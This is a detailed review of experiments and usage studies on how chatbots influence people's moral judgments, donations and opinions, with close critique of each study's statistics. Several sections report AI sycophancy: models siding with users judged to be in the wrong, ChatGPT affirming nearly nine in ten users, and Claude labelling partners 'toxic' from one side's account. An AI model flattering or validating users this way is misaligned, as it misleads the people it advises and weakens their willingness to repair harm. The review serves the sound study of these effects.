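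The data don't support quite so firm a conclusion. The odds ratio linking the ratings to the choice was 2.14 for the imagined button and 1.35 for the real one (1 would mean no link). Only the first was significant, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The test statistic for the real choice implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the link could have been as strong as it was for the imagined one. The laboratory group was larger, but only about 30 of its 192 members left the button alone, roughly as many as in the group of 83, which leaves little information about how they differed from the rest. A Bayesian analysis favoured no link by 5.6 to 1, though that ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers allowed for in advance.

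The difference between 34% and 16% also calls for some caution, because the researchers drew both groups from the same pool of students but don't describe assigning them at random. Many students had doubts about the shocks. On a scale from 0% (certain that the mice would get a shock) to 100% (certain that they wouldn't), the average answer was 55%. Still, only 12 students were completely certain that nothing would happen, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Most students reported strong discomfort, with an average of 5.3 out of 7, which suggests that they took the choice seriously.

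The victims in the study by Bostyn and colleagues were also mice, not people. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out this change, along with the change of harm to electric shocks, and note that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems before. Conduct can also differ from hypothetical judgment when the victims are human. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it.

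A chatbot that changes people's ratings of vignettes might also change how they act. Bostyn and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they compared different people with one another, not the same people before and after persuasion. But researchers can't assume that the two effects are the same size, partly because the starting rates differ. In the laboratory, 84% of the students pressed the button, so a chatbot that argued from outcomes could have raised that figure by at most 16 points, compared with 34 points in the hypothetical version. A chatbot that argued from rules could have lowered the figure further in the laboratory than in the hypothetical version.

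The ten ratings did predict how students felt about the real choice. Students who were more willing to accept a sacrifice doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner. A chatbot that changes people's ratings might therefore make them more comfortable with a choice they would have made anyway. Researchers could test this by having people talk with rule-based and outcome-based models like those Lyu and colleagues built, then giving those people the real choice between the two cages.

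### Transgender rights and moral values

In some live studies, researchers ask participants about public issues instead of trolley problems. These issues are closer to what people argue about at home. Some researchers also ask participants what they intend to do.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could increase support for transgender rights by appealing to values people already held. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 1,430 US adults to a conversation of about six exchanges and 1,447 to no conversation.

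The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's questionnaire answers and told it to frame its case to fit them. For example, it might cite medical associations' guidelines to someone who valued authority, or describe families standing by a transgender child to someone who valued loyalty. They then measured participants' agreement with statements about equal rights, their warmth towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and how likely they were to take supportive action, such as signing a petition or sharing messages online.

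The table shows the differences between the two groups, adjusted for dropout and measured in standard deviations. The paper describes its effects on agreement and intentions as standard deviations, but the standard errors indicate that they are in the units of the survey scales. For example, the standard error for agreement implies a standard deviation of about 1.11, so the published effect of 0.088 is 0.088 / 1.11 = 0.08 standard deviations.

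| Measure | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with equal rights | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Warmth | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Intended actions | 0.18 | 0.03 |

All three immediate effects were statistically significant, though small by the usual benchmarks. The effect on warmth was about 4 points out of 100. None of the effects was significant after a week, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of lasting change.

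The results in the table seem more mixed. Intended actions, the measure closest to conduct, rose most, but the increase had almost disappeared a week later. Agreement with equal rights, the measure closest to a moral view, rose least but was no lower after a week. The effect on agreement may have lost statistical significance only because the follow-up included 1,155 people, fewer than half as many as in the first analysis. With so few people, the true effect after a week could be zero or more than twice the original one.

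Even the immediate results are less secure than those of most randomized trials, because 12.2% of the people assigned to a conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. People who dislike hearing a case for transgender rights were probably the most likely to leave. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics they had measured. But when they assumed that the uneven dropout had distorted the results as much as possible, only the effect on intentions stayed above zero.

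That is encouraging for intentions, but they are still survey answers, like the voting intentions that Lyu and colleagues recorded. The chatbot was also instructed to end by suggesting action. In a conversation that Crabtree and colleagues reproduce, it asks whether the participant might be interested in steps such as contacting lawmakers, and the participant says yes. The survey then asked about similar actions. Some people may have given a high answer because they had just agreed to help and didn't want to contradict themselves. This would explain why intentions rose more than agreement and why they had fallen back a week later.

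The trial can't show whether matching the argument to people's values helped, because no group talked with a chatbot that ignored those values. The tailoring was also incomplete. GPT-4o put the most weight on fairness in about nine in ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about. It used both of a participant's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%.

Right after the conversation, people whose values the chatbot matched had warmed by about 5 points more than people whose values it missed completely. But the researchers didn't assign the degree of matching at random. A participant who is open to persuasion may talk about her values more freely, which gives the chatbot more to match. After a week, the extra warmth was no longer detectable.

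### Eating meat

Whether to eat meat is a moral question that people can act on several times a day. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) had 101 people answer questions about eating meat before and after a brief conversation with GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken significantly.

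The pattern makes sense, since a chatbot can give reasons to think people can be healthy without meat, but it can't refute the fact that most people eat it or that many enjoy the taste. It also means much of the change may be in people's factual beliefs. Someone who learns that she doesn't need meat for protein may become less attached to it without changing her mind about whether killing animals is wrong.

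Karakaş and Jaeger call the study a proof of concept, and it should carry less weight than the trial on transgender rights. They compared the same people before and after, so the changes could also reflect a few minutes' thought about meat or a demand effect. People may also become less committed to meat without eating less of it. Researchers could measure what participants eat by asking them to keep a food diary, or by giving them a restaurant voucher and recording what they order.

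### Does a chatbot make people less generous?

Giving money to charity is easier to observe than diet, and two papers seem to disagree about how chatbots affect it.

In *How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving*, Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2022) used existing data and two experiments to compare interactions with chatbots to interactions with people. They report that interacting with a chatbot favours utilitarian judgments over deontological ones, which lowers the amount people donate. The effect was weaker when the chatbot had a sociable rather than a businesslike style.

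The researchers describe both experiments as scenario-based, which suggests that participants responded to a described situation and probably only said how much they would donate. If so, the experiments have the same weakness as the hypothetical mouse dilemma. The word "impairs" could also mislead, because people gave less after dealing with a chatbot than after dealing with a human, but might have given even less after dealing with no one.

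The proposed explanation is also surprising, because utilitarian philosophers such as Peter Singer argue that people should give far more than they do. But psychologists often use "utilitarian" to describe calculation rather than emotional responses, and someone in a calculating mood might well give less. Still, the link between outlook and donations is only a correlation, like the one behind the policy results in Lyu and colleagues' study.

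Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion with real money in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Participants in the United Kingdom talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or with one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the best performers.

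| Conversation partner | Extra donation compared with control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.2p | 11.3p to 23.1p |
| Canvassers | 6.4p | 0.0p to 12.8p |

These figures come from the June 2026 preprint, which describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. A later version raises the estimates to 21.3p and 6.6p, or more than three times. The ratio is uncertain in both versions because the canvassers' effect may have been close to zero, which could make the ratio very large. The difference, which was 10.8p in the June version (interval 6.4p to 15.1p), is a better guide. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

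### Why the two findings differ

The two papers differ in several ways besides the use of a live conversation. Zhou and colleagues published their paper before ChatGPT existed, when chatbots were much less capable. Claude Opus 4.6 can answer almost any objection with a fluent paragraph, so the models alone might explain much of the difference in results.

The studies also used chatbots for different purposes. Zhou and colleagues studied whether dealing with a machine affects people's morality and, through it, their generosity. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to raise money by explaining what individual donations achieve. Both findings could therefore be true. People may be a little less generous after dealing with a machine that isn't asking for anything than after dealing with a person, and a machine may still be very effective at raising money when told to do so.

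Participants in the British experiment were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. If the coldness that Zhou and colleagues describe comes from knowing that the partner is a machine, the effect they report would have been weak in this experiment.

The comparison group also matters. Canvassers are skilled fundraisers, but in this experiment they had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for the participant to answer. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of such limits. They had elite debaters, including former world champions, argue with participants about British policies such as legalising assisted suicide and admitting more immigrants.

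The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The researchers did not slow Claude down in the donation experiment, so part of its advantage may have come from how much it could write in ten minutes. Canvassers might do much better on a doorstep, where they can talk at normal speed and the other person can see their face.

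So neither paper shows how AI affects generosity in general. Zhou and colleagues did not test a modern model trying to raise money, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how a chatbot affects people's generosity when it isn't asking for money.

### A changed view or a successful request

A donation is real conduct, but it doesn't show that the donor has changed her mind about right and wrong. Most people already think it is good to help children in need. A participant might give 30p because she has come to believe she has a duty to give, which is a change in her moral view. She might give because she has learned what a small donation can pay for, in which case she has changed a belief about the facts and applied the values she already had. Or she might give because someone asked her nicely and only a pound was at stake, in which case she may not have changed her mind about anything.

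Claude's instructions support the second explanation, since the researchers told it to concentrate on what donations achieve. Participants' ratings partly support the third. After the conversation, they rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations the researchers asked about. The largest gaps were in helping people plan how they would give and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Both techniques are meant to get someone to act, and they work even on a person who already agrees. But people who like their conversation partner may give high marks on every question, so the ratings are weak evidence about which technique worked.

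In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points and also affected donations to charity. If people acted because their attitudes had changed, larger changes in attitude should generally go with larger changes in behaviour, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. They may have missed a weak one, and the attitudes weren't necessarily moral judgments. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a signature or a donation as a sign of conviction, and not to assume that a chatbot that changes opinions will also change conduct.

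The best evidence on this point comes from a follow-up to the canvasser experiment. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate to Save the Children. They no longer detected any effect of the conversations. Participants who had come to see giving as a duty should have been more generous the second time too, unless they felt they had already done their share. The result is consistent with the conversations having worked as a request whose effect wore off.

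The follow-up result isn't conclusive, because genuine changes of mind can fade too. In the other experiments, the effects on policy attitudes also shrank considerably over several months, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and it could have missed a small lasting effect.

A better test would include a chatbot that asks for a donation without giving reasons. Suppose people give 40p after a neutral chat, 52p after a request alone and 57p after a full argument. The request would then account for 12p of the increase and the argument for only 5p. Researchers could also ask participants, before and after the chat, how wrong it is for a well-off person to give nothing. If the argument raised donations without changing those ratings, it probably did so without changing people's moral views.

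Even a bare request can't fully separate persuasion from compliance, because an argument for giving to a charity is itself a way of asking. Observing conduct that the chatbot never mentions would be more informative. For example, a participant could discuss the nepotistic manager with a chatbot that argues for strictness, then do a seemingly unrelated task in which she divides a real bonus between a friend and a stranger who worked harder. If she gave the stranger a larger share than people who had chatted about dogs and cats did, she couldn't simply be granting a request, because the chatbot would have asked her for nothing.

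## Moral influence in ordinary use

In most of the moral experiments, researchers chose the question, stated the facts and told the chatbot which side to argue. In ordinary use, people choose the question themselves, describe the facts from their own point of view, may return many times, and usually talk to a model that nobody has told to persuade them. Some of these differences should increase a chatbot's influence and others should reduce it.

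A woman who has hired her nephew over a better-qualified applicant might ask a chatbot whether that was wrong. She is probably asking because she is unsure, which should make her easier to influence. In the Japanese studies by Ikeda and by Tamura and colleagues, people who found decisions hard were more likely to change their answers. But she also knows far more about her nephew and her firm than anyone knows about an invented manager, and she has something to lose if the chatbot says she was wrong. Both should make her harder to influence. People who ask about their own decisions could therefore be either easier or harder to influence than participants who are given a scenario.

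The chatbot has only her account of the situation. If she dwells on her nephew's money troubles and barely mentions the other applicant, even an impartial reader would tend to side with her. A one-sided account should therefore make the chatbot less likely to reverse her view and more likely to strengthen it. Few of the moral experiments tested whether a chatbot can strengthen a view someone already holds. The Hong Kong chatbot, for example, argued against each participant's initial position.

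Repeated conversations should increase influence if they push in the same direction and each shift hasn't fully faded before the next. If each conversation moves a user's rating by 0.1 points and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next one, the shift levels off at 0.2 points, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If only a tenth fades each time, it levels off at 1 point. No one seems to have measured this rate of fading for moral views. Effects can also shrink with repetition. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that, over 20 sessions in a month, a relationship-seeking version of a model made people feel better at first, but the benefit diminished as the sessions went on.

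A model should influence users less when it hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Some influence remains, since the model may still lean towards certain views or towards whatever the user already thinks.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people's judgments of their own conduct.

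Researchers first gave 11 models three kinds of text: ordinary requests for advice, statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One person had hung trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top Reddit commenter explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash with them, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

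The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of the results for the three kinds of text (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero, and the main text gives no human rate for the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used hypothetical conflicts adapted from posts that Reddit users had condemned and GPT-4o had approved. Participants imagined they had written the post and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. In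 the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a live model set up to either endorse or criticise their actions.

The table shows how far ratings after the agreeable reply or chat differed from ratings after the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
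| Hypothetical conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly affected these ratings. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it did not influence them more. Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern with moral advice.

The live chat had a smaller effect than the fixed replies, although supporters of live designs would expect the opposite. But participants in the live experiment were also judging something they had really done, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The difference seems to lie in how people responded to criticism. Working back from the paper's percentages, people who met an agreeable AI were about equally sure of themselves in all three experiments, with average ratings of about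 5.1 to 5.3. People who met a critical one averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 for the hypothetical conflicts but 4.2 for their own. This fits the guess that knowledge and self-interest make people harder to move towards an unwelcome verdict.

These averages don't show how much each AI changed people's ratings, because every participant met either an endorsing AI or a critical one. The researchers list the lack of a neutral comparison among their limitations. If people in the live experiment would have rated themselves at 5.2 without any chat, the endorsing AI had no effect on the average and the critical AI lowered it by a point. If they would have said 4.2, the endorsing AI was responsible for the whole difference. The paper's title assumes something closer to the second case. A neutral AI may not provide the missing baseline, since the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies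 as approval. A group that recalled a conflict and rated it without consulting anyone would avoid that problem.

In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which may partly explain the difference.

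In all three experiments, participants thought the agreeable responses were better, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. In ordinary use, people choose their own adviser, so that preference could decide which kind of advice they get. Someone who wants support may also find criticism irrelevant. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* observes that people asking for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction.

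It isn't clear how far the results extend to serious disputes. The researchers deliberately asked for conflicts that were ambiguous, so that beliefs had room to change, and relatively low-stakes, to avoid distressing anyone (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). A person who has brooded for years over a quarrel with her sister may not change her view much after an eight-turn conversation of either kind.

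### An ordinary chatbot and a real donation

Unlike most advisers, the critical model in the live experiment was designed to disapprove. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead used ChatGPT-5.5 with no instruction to persuade. They entered about 420 people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant, and some decided alone.

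People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test statistic implies that ChatGPT's true effect, compared with no advice, was between about £10 less and £1 more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money, it added 17p to donations from a £1 bonus, which in proportion would be nearly £17 here. That instruction is the obvious possible explanation for the contrast, but it may not account for all of it, because the models, charities and sums were also different.

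The transcripts suggest why ChatGPT had so little effect. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model was much less generous once a user had described her own plans. Testing a model in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to the moral advice it gives people.

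Participants also rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), whereas Myers and Everett's participants, who read identical justifications from both kinds of adviser, trusted AI less. In this study, the human advisers were other survey participants, who wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with ChatGPT's 525, so participants may have been rewarding effort. The higher ratings clearly didn't lead to larger donations.

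Maier and colleagues measured how much people gave but did not measure how justified they felt. Someone who planned to keep the money and did so might have left the chat more comfortable with her decision. That effect would not show up in the donation data, though it is the kind the sycophancy experiments would lead us to expect.

### Moral questions in 1.5 million conversations

It is hard to say how many people ask chatbots for moral guidance, because the available surveys cover broader categories. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of Americans under 30 had asked it for relationship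 advice. A relationship question might be a moral one, such as whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, or a practical one, such as what to write in a birthday card.

The closest thing to a count comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to make "inauthentic" value judgments, meaning ones out of line with their own guiding principles. Those principles seldom appear in transcripts, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which they defined as a user delegating moral judgments to the AI. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

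| Potential for distortion | Typical conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks, and the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these make up about 1 conversation in 50. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, as the paper assumes, that would be nearly 2 million a day. The true number of conversations about right and wrong is probably higher, because the researchers rated a conversation "none" when Claude helped someone clarify their own values and offered several perspectives.

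The paper gives rates by topic only for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions combined. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture or on health and wellness, and under 1% of those on software. In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, users most often wanted Claude to judge someone in their lives. Many also asked about their own conduct, or whether they were compatible with someone. They nearly always asked for the judgment directly and rarely disputed it. Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing only the user's side.

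Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's value judgment had demonstrably become distorted, although they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They warn against taking this as reassurance, because they could detect a distorted judgment only if the user recognised it and expressed regret in the same conversation. They would have missed a user who adopted Claude's view of her partner and was content with it.

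Another, more basic limitation of transcripts is that they don't record what the user thought beforehand. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may have decided months ago that he is, in which case Claude only confirmed her view. Transcripts also don't show what she would have concluded if she had asked a friend. Even a clear change of mind wouldn't count as distortion under the paper's definition if a good argument had brought her judgment closer to her own values.

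The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still differ often on whether a conversation was mild or moderate. In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average, consistent with the preference for agreeable replies in the experiments. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or who chose to leave a rating.

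To learn whether views change in ordinary use, researchers could recruit people who already plan to ask a chatbot a moral question. Everyone would first rate their own conduct. A randomly chosen half would then ask their question right away, while the rest would wait a week. Both groups would rate their conduct again before the second group asked. Random assignment would keep the comparison fair even though people asked their own questions and gave one-sided accounts.

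### Following advice

Follow-up surveys can provide some of the information missing from transcripts. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal question about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

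But 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they followed the advice, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap is hard to interpret, because a suggestion to try a new walking route is easier to follow than one to confront a colleague. Some people will also have counted advice to do what they already intended. The survey relied on people's own reports, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the first footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggests.

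Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal details raised the overall share who reported following it from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small gain that could matter more as chatbots store more information about their users. Following the advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

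None of this is direct evidence about moral views. A man who apologises to his brother because GPT-4o suggested it may still think he did nothing wrong. But if people act on a chatbot's relationship advice at anything like these rates, the advice could affect how they treat one another without changing their moral views.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

Answers to factual questions can also influence people's opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the histories of people of colour. Participants read summaries either from Wikipedia or by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, or to adopt a liberal or conservative outlook.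 All the summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then asked participants for their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
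| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's summaries, written without any political instruction, left readers an average of 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia's did. This is the best evidence here that a model can shift opinions without being instructed to, but it is not robust. The difference was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and further analyses found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4o changed readers' initial opinions, because Wikipedia's account may itself be slanted. Readers saw fixed text on a topic they hadn't chosen.

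Karell said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects were modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots for factual information. Whether they compound depends on how quickly each effect fades. The experiment had only one session, so it didn't test for compounding.

A built-in leaning and sycophancy would also affect a population differently. A model that leans the same way with everyone could shift average opinion, while one that sides with each user could make people on every side more certain without changing the average. Researchers who compare only average ratings would miss this second effect.

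### How old the tested models are

Krügel and colleagues used advice from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. The live experiments by Lyu and colleagues and the advice experiments by Landes and colleagues both used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The Hong Kong chatbot ran on Doubao 1.5. Someone who opens a chatbot in late 2026 will probably use a different model, and there are reasons to expect both more and less influence than these studies found.

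Newer models are generally more persuasive when instructed to persuade, judging by the difference between two versions of GPT-4o in the British political experiments and by Claude's success at raising money. Studies of older models instructed to argue a position may therefore underestimate the effect of current ones. But developers also change how models respond to moral questions. ChatGPT, for example, stopped taking a side on the trolley problem, so it no longer gives users a recommendation they could follow.

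The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Anthropic says rates have been declining across generations of its models, which would weaken the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. Yet ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed nearly nine in ten of the people who consulted it about the lottery. That figure includes implicit approval, so it can't be compared directly with the 51% for the Reddit posts, which includes only explicit approval.

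Users have also changed. In 2022, fluent moral advice from a machine was a novelty. People who have since seen chatbots make mistakes may be warier of their advice, or may have grown used to following it.

Researchers could separate these changes. Showing screenshots from 2022 to new participants would reveal whether readers have become easier or harder to influence, because the text is the same. To measure how much the models matter, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the same cases with either an old model, while it remains available, or a current one, under the same instructions. A third group would talk to the current model without any instructions, since most people use that version.
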